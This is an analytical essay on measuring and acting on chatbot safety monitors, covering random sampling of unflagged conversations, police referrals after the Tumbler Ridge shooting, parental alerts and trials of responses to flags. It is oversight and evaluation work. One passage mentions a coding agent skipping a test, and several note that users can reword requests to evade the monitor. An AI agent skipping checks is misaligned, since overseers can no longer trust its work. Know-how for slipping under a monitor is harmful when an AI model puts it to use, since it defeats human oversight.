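Suppose that over three months the deployer confirms 40 reports of harm from people who didn't know whether the monitor had flagged the conversation. If the monitor had flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity to reported harm is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. Without the reports, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations to find 40 missed cases.

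A monitor's sensitivity to reported harm may differ from its sensitivity to all harm. A victim of harassment may complain, but a user who got help making a weapon won't. The monitor will look better than it is if people mostly report blatant cases, and worse if most reports come from people whose problem it failed to stop. The deployer should therefore use reports as leads instead of counting them as part of a random sample. It should search the rest of its traffic for similar conversations and add the confirmed ones to the automated reviewer's test set. Having no complaints about a type of harm is weak evidence that the monitor catches it, especially if the victims don't know that a chatbot was involved.

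### Adaptive audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to find individual cases of unpaid tax and estimate the total. It uses risk scores to choose most of the returns it audits. Each year it audits about 15,000 others, chosen at random within groups based on income and claimed tax credits, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

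One study tested selection methods on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, and let each method choose 600 returns a year. The "adaptive bins" method predicts how much tax each return under-reports and groups returns by predicted risk. It picks riskier groups more often but chooses at random within each group, then weights each result by the inverse of that return's probability of being selected.

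| Method | Under-reported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

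Auditing only the tax returns with the highest predictions found the most money, but the resulting estimate of total under-reporting was off by 16% on average. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random more than halved that error and found only about 5% less money. Adaptive bins removed almost all of the average error, but any single estimate could easily be off by a quarter. The method can also set a minimum sampling rate for each group, which makes the estimates vary less.

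Henderson and colleagues make a strong case for mixing the two aims, but a tax agency learns much more from a small random sample than a chatbot deployer would. Almost half of their random audits found at least $200 of under-reported tax, whereas only one in 10,000 of the conversations that the invented monitor doesn't flag is harmful. If the deployer spent a tenth of its budget reading 200 random unflagged conversations a month, it would find a missed case about once every four years. It therefore needs an automated reviewer to read a much larger random sample.

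Random audits also burden honest taxpayers. Similarly, reading random unflagged conversations intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing to attract attention. The deployer can remove names before review and limit who reads the conversations.

Adaptive sampling chooses cases to review based on past results, so it may miss unfamiliar failures. Suppose a new version of the assistant starts giving wrong doses for children's medicines, a fault absent from the monitor's training data. The monitor gives these conversations low scores, so reviewers don't read them. Without reviewed examples to train on, it keeps scoring them low. The tax audits partly avoided this problem, perhaps because noisy predictions and yearly changes in the mix of returns led even the method that used only the highest predictions to audit many ordinary returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental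 variety may not be enough in a larger population.

Deployers already use adaptive methods to choose what to review. OpenAI's LASER, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models in repeated rounds of sampling to find conversations that are useful for safety evaluation. This kind of search can make reviews much more productive, but it shouldn't replace the random sample.

### Splitting the budget each month

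With 2,000 reviews a month, the deployer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 200 reviews for unflagged conversations drawn completely at random. People read these whatever any monitor or automated reviewer scored them.
2. Have an automated reviewer read a random 5% of unflagged traffic, and reserve 500 reviews for the conversations it picks out.
3. Spend 1,100 reviews on the highest-scoring flags, where most of the harm that reviewers can find is.
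4. Spend the last 200 on a random sample of the remaining flags, to learn how many of those are harmful.
5. Record each conversation's probability of review when drawing the sample, because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards.

With the score groups used earlier, the results would be roughly:

| Reviews spent on | Number | Harmful conversations found |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged conversations | 200 | 0.02 |
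| Unflagged conversations picked out by the automated reviewer | 500 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring flags | 1,100 | 347 |
| Random sample of the other flags | 200 | 6 |

Reviewers would find about 357 harmful conversations this month, about a sixth fewer than the 431 they would find by reading only the highest-scoring flags. In exchange, the deployer would learn what the monitor misses. If any missed case could be catastrophic, the deployer should hire more people to read the flags instead of cutting the random samples.

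The 200 random reviews are meant to catch common problems that nobody expected, such as the wrong medicine doses. They will almost never find the rare harm the monitor was built for. Over a year, the 2,400 random reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any problem that affects one unflagged conversation in 800. Reviewers should get these conversations in the same queue as the flagged ones, without knowing which are which, since they may read less carefully if they expect to find nothing. The deployer can add a few known harmful conversations to check whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

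At the end of each month, the deployer should combine the new results with earlier ones, as long as the monitor and the traffic haven't changed much. It can then move some reviews from groups whose estimates are already precise enough to groups that had more harm than expected. Neyman's formula is a useful guide for groups where reviewers have found at least a few dozen harmful cases. A group where they have found none should keep its minimum number of reviews, because a small clean sample doesn't show that the group is safe.

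If one of the 200 random reviews reveals the kind of harm the monitor is meant to catch, the deployer should investigate at once. If the monitor missed only 100 cases a month, the chance of finding one this way would be 2%, so a find suggests that the monitor may be missing far more. That one case would count as almost 4,900 conversations in the month's estimate, which is far too uncertain to publish but a good reason to search all traffic for similar cases. The deployer should record the results of that search separately from the random sample and use them to improve the monitor.

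Old results may no longer apply after a new model, a new product or a change to the monitor. The deployer should then review two or three times as many randomly sampled cases for a month or two, even though reviewers will find less harm.

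## Decisions with serious consequences for a person

When reviewers find a conversation that suggests someone is in danger or may hurt others, the deployer may close the account, alert a teenager's parents or contact the police. A mistaken police referral can send armed officers to an innocent person's home, and failing to report a real threat can allow an attack to happen. These decisions need evidence about the particular person, but the deployer often has only what that person typed.

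### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She went on to kill six people at the local secondary school and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI closed her account. But the reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" of violence required to refer her to the police.

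The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite its ban, and that its system for catching banned users had missed it.

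A more sensitive monitor would not have changed the June 2025 decision, because the monitor flagged the account and the reviewers recognised the violation. The dispute is about the criterion for calling the police. The reviewers may have applied it correctly, since an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened the criterion. Its reviewers now recognise that someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the weapon and the time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today, and that it began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If they did, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. A deployer that loosens its criteria should recheck recent cases that it narrowly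 decided not to refer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). Families of the victims have sued the company.

### What one attack can show about a threshold

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that someone whose account fell below OpenAI's threshold can go on to kill. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody, and O'Leary gives no figure for them.

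Suppose a shooting like this is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and referrals would prevent one in five planned shootings. Under the earlier threshold formula, a referral is then justified if the risk of an attack is at least one in 2,001, or about 0.05%. The next table shows what one attack in a group of 40, 2,000 or 50,000 similar accounts would imply.

| Similar accounts | Share that led to an attack | 95% confidence interval | Referrals per attack prevented |
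|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.001% to 0.28% | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.00005% to 0.01% | 250,000 |

If there were 40 similar accounts, OpenAI should have referred all of them. If there were 2,000, the evidence wouldn't be enough to decide whether to refer them, and if there were 50,000, referring them all would have done far more harm than good. These figures are somewhat biased towards referral, because people only started asking about this group of accounts after one of them had led to an attack.

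O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account has the same weakness. Anyone who knows about an attack can write a rule that would have caught the attacker. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI refers under it.

A reliable estimate would take far more data than any company is likely to have. If the true risk were one in 2,000, a deployer would have to follow about 20,000 similar accounts to see ten attacks, and even then its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. At 800 cases a year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI now refers people to the police, collecting 20,000 would take 25 years. Showing that a group is below the cut-off would take fewer accounts, but still about 6,000 with no attacks.

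Deployers therefore have to learn from more common outcomes, such as whether the police found a weapon or a credible plan. If the police find one or the other in 5% of referrals, 200 referrals would produce about ten cases. These outcomes are imperfect substitutes, because most people who own a gun and write violent messages never shoot anyone. Deployers can still use them to check whether reviewers are picking out people whom the police consider dangerous.

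### Police referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says its referrals help disrupt violent plots. It did not publish how many accounts its reviewers considered, which countries' police received the referrals, or how many referrals led to charges. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter.

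ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI referred about one in five million of them. This rate doesn't show how many of the referrals were right, or how many dangerous people OpenAI decided not to refer. A rise from the previous quarter would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more threats, a lower threshold for referral or more users.

One of the two news stories OpenAI linked to in support of its statement is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around June 20, so his case can't be one of the third quarter's 200. His lawyer denies that he is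 guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious fault, because a sentence about killing someone can mean something different in answer to a question about a novel than as a sudden announcement.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals by Anthropic. In August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He later said he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him. About six weeks after that conversation, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night, she told it that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies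 arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

These outcomes don't show whether Anthropic was right. A man can be dangerous without being charged, and an arrest doesn't prove that a woman would have attacked anyone. But a named target and a claimed weapon are much stronger evidence than violent scenarios, so both referrals seem reasonable on the reported facts.

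The handling of the San Francisco case is easier to criticise. The user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, which is slow for a threat to kill. The company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive. Staff in that position may overreact, or hesitate for fear of seeming to use the police for the company's benefit.

Brinsa mainly objects that Anthropic hasn't published who makes these decisions, how quickly or at what threshold. He cites a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who looked for this information at Anthropic, Baidu and Meta and also questioned the companies' chatbots. The terms of service clearly listed what users may not do but contained little about who handles violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't know Anthropic's thresholds. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that human moderators review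 threats in real time, although the terms for an ERNIE service allow the operator to review conversations but don't require it to. Users can't rely on a chatbot's account of a process it has no access to, so the company has to publish its own.

### Alerts to parents

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that they may get an alert in rare cases where OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

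Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for children, describes its two tests of these alerts in *ChatGPT for Teens*. In the first, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played one of four teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one cut herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit statements, such as a request for a plan to die, but no parent account received an alert.

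The second test ran for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough to warrant crisis help. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another such account, 251 of them serious. Two alerts arrived again, this time within an hour of testing on those topics.

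A parent needs one timely alert about each crisis, not one per message. In the test described in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), all 450 prompts came from a single account, and its parent would have learned about both the suicidal messages and the eating disorder. The headline compares alerts with prompts rather than with crises, so it sounds as if the system missed more than 99% of crises.

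The new accounts are better evidence of failure, because each represents a separate teenager. If there were 13 and none produced an alert, the system probably catches at most 21% of such first disclosures. However, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many. If only four had been linked for long enough, the system might catch as many as 53%.

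Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. That may be right, but one alert came only three hours after the first crisis-level message, which suggests that weeks of such messages aren't always necessary. A better test would link every account a day in advance and vary history and severity separately. It would also include harmless conversations, such as a student's questions for an essay about suicide, because these tests didn't measure false alerts.

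There could be many false alerts. Suppose 10 million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is the share OpenAI estimated for all its users. A system that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would send 12,000 correct alerts a week and almost 10,000 false ones. If the errors were independent, a teenager who showed no such signs all year would have a 5% chance of causing a false alert in that time. Many parents would accept that, but some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot or unlink their accounts. Common Sense Media points out that some mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes. Crises are much more common among those apps' users, so a larger share of their alerts is likely to be correct.

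An alert can also be dangerous when the flag is correct. In the test, the testers posed as "Amara", a suicidal teenager who lives with an abusive father, and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, but a message to her father could have put a real girl in that position in greater danger. Alerting a crisis counsellor or another adult would be safer. The deployer should let teenagers name a second trusted adult in advance, and reviewers should look for signs of abuse at home before they alert a parent.

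The assistant's own reply is the quickest help and reaches teenagers without linked accounts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that when crisis help was called for, ChatGPT named a crisis line in 33% of replies before the teen mode launched and 23% afterwards, though it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The underlying model may also have changed between the tests, so the teen mode didn't necessarily cause the drop. OpenAI could make ChatGPT name crisis lines more often without deciding whether to contact anyone's parents.

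### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A correct review is useless if the result doesn't reach the people who act on it. In October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student with a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal didn't realise it had been cancelled and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the county police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

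The district has to record what happened to the student to recognize this case as a failure. Its reviewers correctly dismissed a false flag, so the district would count the case as a success if it measured only their verdicts.

The alert had reached several people, and any of them could start a police response. A safer system would send unreviewed alerts only to reviewers and let one person on duty call the police. If others must see an alert immediately because a gunman could already be in the building, the cancellation should go to all of them, and each should have to confirm it. Similarly, a chatbot company that withdraws a referral should contact every agency that received it, including any to which the police forwarded it.

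### Arguments for and against wider referral

One argument for referring more people to the police is that the police may have information the company lacks. A company may know only that a user has written about shooting people, while the police may know that officers have already been called to her home or that she has access to guns. Each may have too little evidence to act on alone. A referral lets the police combine the evidence, and they can still decide to do nothing.

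Banning someone without referring them to the police can also make matters worse. The company can no longer monitor the user, who may open another account or move to another service, and nobody else learns of the danger. When reviewers are worried enough to discuss calling the police, a ban alone does little to reduce that danger.

Privacy is a strong objection, because people tell chatbots things they would never publish. If writing a violent fantasy can lead to a police visit, people can't safely use a chatbot to write diaries or fiction. Supporters of referral can reply that doctors and therapists also break confidentiality to prevent serious violence. That justifies an exception for serious danger, but not passing on every conversation that breaks a company's rules on violent content. It also doesn't justify handing over a user's whole history when a few conversations contain the evidence.

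Wrongful police contact can be traumatic and occasionally deadly, and the risk is greater for someone in a mental health crisis. A company can reduce the risk by explaining its uncertainty and suggesting a visit by a mental health team. But it can't control what the police do, especially when one country's police pass the information to another's. A company's estimate of the harm from a mistaken referral should reflect how police behave where the user lives. If an unnecessary visit did 10 units of harm instead of 1, the cut-off in the earlier example would rise from 0.05% to 0.5%.

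Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. After a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, many US states adopted similar duties. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by 5%. One possible reason is that patients with violent thoughts avoided therapy or hid those thoughts. This is a single study of therapists, and other differences between states could have affected the result, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings always reduce violence.

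A clear public rule can reduce this fear. OpenAI's criterion for notifying the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which doesn't cover someone who is a danger only to herself. Many suicidal users won't know this unless the company tells them plainly.

Overall, these arguments favour OpenAI's more flexible criterion over its old one, because few attackers will describe a full plan to a chatbot. The companies should refer people when there is specific evidence of danger, even if an attack remains unlikely. The arguments don't favour referring everyone banned for violent content.

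### Evidence, responsibility and the choice of step

Serious action should require evidence about the person that is independent of the flag. Suppose one user in 10 million commits a mass shooting in a given year, and a flag confirmed by a reviewer multiplies the odds by 500. The flagged user's risk is still only one in 20,000. Now suppose reviewers also find something ten times as common among attackers as among other people with confirmed flags, such as a recent attempt to buy a gun. The risk rises to about one in 2,000, which meets the cut-off in the earlier example. Having a second reviewer read the same violent passage would raise the estimate much less.

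One named person should decide, after hearing from the reviewers and a specialist. A deputy should be available at night and at weekends. The person who decides shouldn't work on the product or in public relations, and shouldn't be a target of the threat. If the company is the target, an outside expert should review the decision, but an urgent call to the police shouldn't wait for the review.

The decision-maker should choose the least harmful step that is likely to be enough:

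| What the reviewers find | Suitable step |
|---|---|
| Violent fiction with no link to real people | None |
| Serious misuse, but no sign of danger to anyone | A warning or a ban |
| A teenager in distress but not in immediate danger | Crisis resources and encouragement to talk to a trusted adult |
| A teenager in immediate danger, with no sign of abuse at home | An alert to a parent, with the time of the conversation and advice on what to do |
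| A teenager in immediate danger who may be unsafe at home | Contact with emergency or child protection services |
| A credible threat to other people | An urgent police referral with the surrounding conversation |

Alerts should include the time, because without it a parent can't tell whether the danger is minutes or days old. The alerts Common Sense Media received didn't include it.

The decision-maker should write down the evidence, the most likely innocent explanation, the milder steps considered and the reasons for rejecting them. This record is equally important when they decide not to act. If the person later commits a crime, investigators will find it hard to ignore what they have learned since, and a record made at the time shows what the reviewers could reasonably have concluded. It also lets the deployer find old cases when its criteria change.

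### Appeals and published counts

OpenAI lets users appeal bans. An appeal is fair only if the user knows which rule she allegedly broke and the reviewer wasn't involved in the original decision. She should also be able to export her work while she waits, unless the files are dangerous.

As with age prediction, successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. Suppose a deployer bans 1,000 users, 100 of them appeal and 40 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 4% of the bans were mistakes. If an audit then finds that 10% of the bans nobody appealed were mistaken, the total rises to 130 mistaken bans, or 13%.

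A police referral can't wait for an appeal, since warning the user could increase the danger. The deployer should tell the user once the police agree that it is safe, and let her add her explanation to the record. If the referral was a mistake, the deployer should send a correction to every agency involved. It should also send one to parents who received a false alert about their teenager, so that the teenager doesn't have to convince them alone that the alert was wrong.

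Deployers should also publish how many cases reach each stage and what happens to them. An invented report for one quarter might contain:

| Stage or outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged for possible violence | 400,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | 20,000 |
| Investigated in depth | 800 |
| Referred to the police | 200 |
| Referred, and police found a credible plan | 20 |
| Referred, and police found a criminal threat but no plan | 30 |
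| Referred, and police found no danger | 110 |
| Referred, outcome unknown | 40 |

Readers could work out from these figures that between 10% and 30% of the people referred had a credible plan, depending on the unknown outcomes, and that the deployer investigated 600 people without referring them. An independent body could check how many of those 600 later committed serious violence and publish only the total, so the deployer wouldn't have to track former users itself.

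OpenAI already publishes some of these counts. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency government requests for user data. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including referrals by country, bans or the error rates of its age prediction. For parental alerts, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks how long they take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. A company that publishes those two figures should also publish the number of false alerts, because it could improve both by alerting far more parents.

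## Checking that acting on flags does good

To find out whether acting on flags leaves anyone better off, a deployer has to compare what happens when it acts on them with what happens when it doesn't. Even complete public counts of alerts and referrals wouldn't show this, because an accurate monitor can be useless if the problems it flags would have gone away by themselves or if the response doesn't work.

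### An accurate alert that didn't help

Acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients. These patients die in hospital nearly ten times as often as others. The injury causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. A routine blood test reveals it, so many hospitals have software that alerts doctors.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of such an alert on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. When the software detected the condition, it randomly assigned the patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. In the usual-care group, the software recorded the alerts but showed them to nobody.

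The flags were wrong for only 11 of the 6,030 patients, because of laboratory errors. The alerts also changed patients' care. Staff recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered intravenous drips for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had got worse, needed dialysis or died. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the alerts runs from a 7% lower risk to a 13% higher one, which excludes the 20% reduction that the researchers thought would justify interrupting doctors.

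The results differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% under usual care. In the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% died in the alert group and 9.0% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. The death rate there had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, and adjusting for differences between patients only reduced the excess risk from 82% to 58%. But these hospitals had only 92 deaths in the trial, and the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results. They checked extra fluids, drugs and the number of other alerts, but found no cause. Alerts may have distracted doctors from more important work or pushed them into unnecessary treatment.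 Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, which seems right. Still, it is worrying enough that a deployer should check the effects of its own alerts separately in each place that uses them. The trial's planned safety checks combined all six hospitals, which could have hidden the problem.

Adding instructions to the alert doesn't necessarily help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert that came with recommended steps on 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated acute kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidney outcomes were no better. However, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, though not with fewer deaths.

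### Finding more cases without preventing harm

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, which began in 1999, didn't cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as a cheap extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, while the death rate from it had stayed the same. Nearly all the patients had surgery. About 11% of those operated on were left short of the hormone that controls blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

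This is overdiagnosis, the detection of real disease that would never have made the person ill. It differs from a false positive because a pathologist examining these tumours would confirm that they were cancer. Surgery might in principle have kept deaths from rising, but only if dangerous cancers had increased fifteenfold and surgery had offset that increase almost exactly.

In AI deployment, the equivalent is a correct flag for a problem that would never have hurt anyone. A student may depend on a chatbot during her exams and then stop using it. A coding agent may skip a test that its code would have passed. Careful reviewers would confirm both flags, so they would not lower the monitor's positive predictive value.

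Overdiagnosis can also make a useless response look successful. Suppose a deployer contacts 1,000 users a month whom reviewers have confirmed as dependent on its chatbot, and 200 of them later come to harm. The deployer then widens its definition of dependence and contacts 15,000 users a month, and the same 200 come to harm. The share of contacted users who stay well rises from 80% to almost 99%, even though the wider programme helped nobody.

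Harmless cases can still help improve a model. An agent that skips an unimportant test may later skip an important one, so a deployer has reason to train out the habit even if interrupting each user would be pointless.

### Ten questions to ask first

In 1968, the World Health Organization published ten criteria for deciding whether to screen people for a disease. James Wilson, a British medical official, and Gunner Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote them. HealthKnowledge, a British public health training site, lists the criteria, which a deployer can turn into questions:

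| Criterion for screening | Question for a deployer |
|---|---|
| The disease is important | How much harm does the problem do, and to how many people? |
| A treatment exists | What will happen after a flag, and what evidence suggests that it helps? |
| Facilities are available | Are there enough reviewers and specialists to follow up the flags? |
| The disease has a detectable early stage | Does the flag come early enough to prevent the harm? |
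| A suitable test exists | What are the monitor's error rates on this service's own traffic? |
| People accept the test | Would users accept the monitoring if they knew how it worked? |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | What happens to flagged cases if nobody acts? |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Which findings lead to which action, including in borderline cases? |
| The cost is reasonable | Would the same money prevent more harm if it went into fixing the model? |
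| Screening is continuous | Who will check the monitor next year, and what would make them switch it off? |

Wilson and Jungner thought that having a treatment was perhaps the most important criterion for screening. The kidney alerts met several of the others, since the condition is serious and a blood test detects it well, but doctors have no proven way to stop it getting worse. Reliance flags have a similar weakness, because a deployer may be able to detect heavy reliance but rarely knows how many users would cut back without help, or which kind of help works.

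The criteria are easier to agree with than to apply. In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues found more than 50 later lists of screening criteria. They report that critics call the original criteria vague and that countries applying them to the same disease reach different decisions. A deployer should therefore write down the evidence for each answer, including any figures it has, so that others can challenge it.

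### Randomising the response

Wilson and Jungner also warned that once doctors regard a treatment as normal, withholding it from some patients to test it seems unethical, even if nobody has shown that it works. A deployer therefore has the best opportunity to run a trial of a response to a flag when it first introduces that response.

In the simplest trial, which copies the kidney study, the deployer randomly gives half of the flagged users the response and only records the flags for the rest. The comparison group is essential because people often get a flag at their worst moment and then improve anyway. If 40% of users flagged for distress would feel better a week later without any contact, a deployer that contacts all of them will see 40% improve even if the contact does nothing, and may conclude that it helped.

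Withholding the response to test whether it helps is acceptable only if its benefit is in real doubt and waiting isn't dangerous. A deployer could reasonably test a scam warning this way, but it shouldn't withhold a helpline number from someone who is suicidal. It could instead compare two ways of offering help.

If the deployer is confident that warnings help in high-scoring conversations, it can randomise only near the warning threshold, which is about 2% in the invented service. Warning and not warning are about equally good there, so neither group loses much. But the result may not hold for conversations with much higher scores.

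The deployer should usually randomise users instead of conversations, because a warning in one conversation may change how a user behaves in later ones. Wilson and colleagues randomised patients, but the same doctors treated both groups and could have learned from the alerts to spot the condition without them. The researchers enlarged the trial by 20% to allow for this, but noted that adding patients wouldn't remove the bias.

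The outcome measured should be harm rather than the number of flags. A scammer who gets a warning may reword his next request, which reduces flags without protecting anyone. Reviewers who don't know which group a user was in should therefore read a sample of later conversations from both groups, including unflagged ones. MASAI likewise counted the cancers that appeared between screenings as well as those that screening found. Users who ignore the warning should still be counted in the group that received it, since leaving them out would make the warning look more effective than it is in practice.

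### How many cases a trial needs

Write *p* for the rate of harm without the response and *q* for the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose the invented service tests a warning that prevents a fifth of the harm. It has 20,880 flags a month, and each comes from a different user. The size of the trial depends on which harm it counts:

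| Outcome | Rate without a warning | Flags needed in both groups | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues to be harmful | 4.3% | 15,700 | 23 days |
| Someone suffers a serious loss or injury | 0.1% | 706,000 | 34 months |
| Someone dies | 0.001% | 71 million | 280 years |

The first trial is practical, although reviewers who can read 5,000 conversations a month would need just over three months to judge its outcomes. The trial of serious losses would take almost three years, during which the chatbot and its users would probably change. No single deployer could run the trial of deaths.

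For rare harms, the number of people harmed during the trial determines how small an effect it can detect. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in harm takes about 635 harmed people, regardless of how many harmless flags the trial includes. If the response halves the harm, about 71 are enough, so the trial of serious losses would last only four and a half months.

Deployers can pool their results or use a more common outcome as a substitute. The substitute should be as close to the real harm as possible, because it can improve when the harm does not. The kidney alerts, for example, improved the recording of diagnoses but not patients' health. In a trial of scam warnings, it is much better to measure whether users sent the money than whether they read the warning.

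### When randomising individuals isn't possible

A deployer can introduce a response in stages, for example by switching it on in one country after another in random order. The countries still waiting serve as a comparison. Researchers in the United Kingdom used this design to test alerts for acute kidney injury across 24,059 episodes. Wilson and colleagues report that hospital stays got shorter but mortality didn't change.

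Comparing outcomes before and after a change is less reliable. A study of 64,512 patients found that mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after hospitals introduced software to help doctors manage kidney injury. Mortality among patients without kidney injury didn't change, which is some evidence that the software helped. But treatment of kidney injury may have been improving anyway. Similarly, a chatbot deployer that launches a warning and a new model in the same month will have difficulty telling which one affected outcomes.

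If the deployer must treat everyone above a threshold, it can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced this method, called regression discontinuity, in 1960 to study scholarship awards. Suppose the invented service warns users when the score reaches 2%. If harm follows in 1.9% of conversations just below that score but only 1.5% of those just above it, the warning probably prevented some harm, since without it the rate should rise slightly with the score.

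The estimate applies only near the threshold, and it usually needs several times as many cases as a randomised trial. It also fails if another response starts at the same threshold, or if users can adjust their wording to stay just below it. The deployer should record each case's exact score and the threshold in force at the time, because it can't do the analysis without them.

### How success changes a monitor's figures

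An effective response to flags makes the monitor look worse. If harmful conversations in the invented service drop from 1,000 to 500, the monitor flags 450 harmful conversations and 19,990 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value falls from 4.3% to 2.2%, although its sensitivity and false-positive rate haven't changed.

Almost the same figures would appear if harm stayed constant and scammers learned to avoid the monitor:

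| | Before | Harm halves | Sensitivity halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
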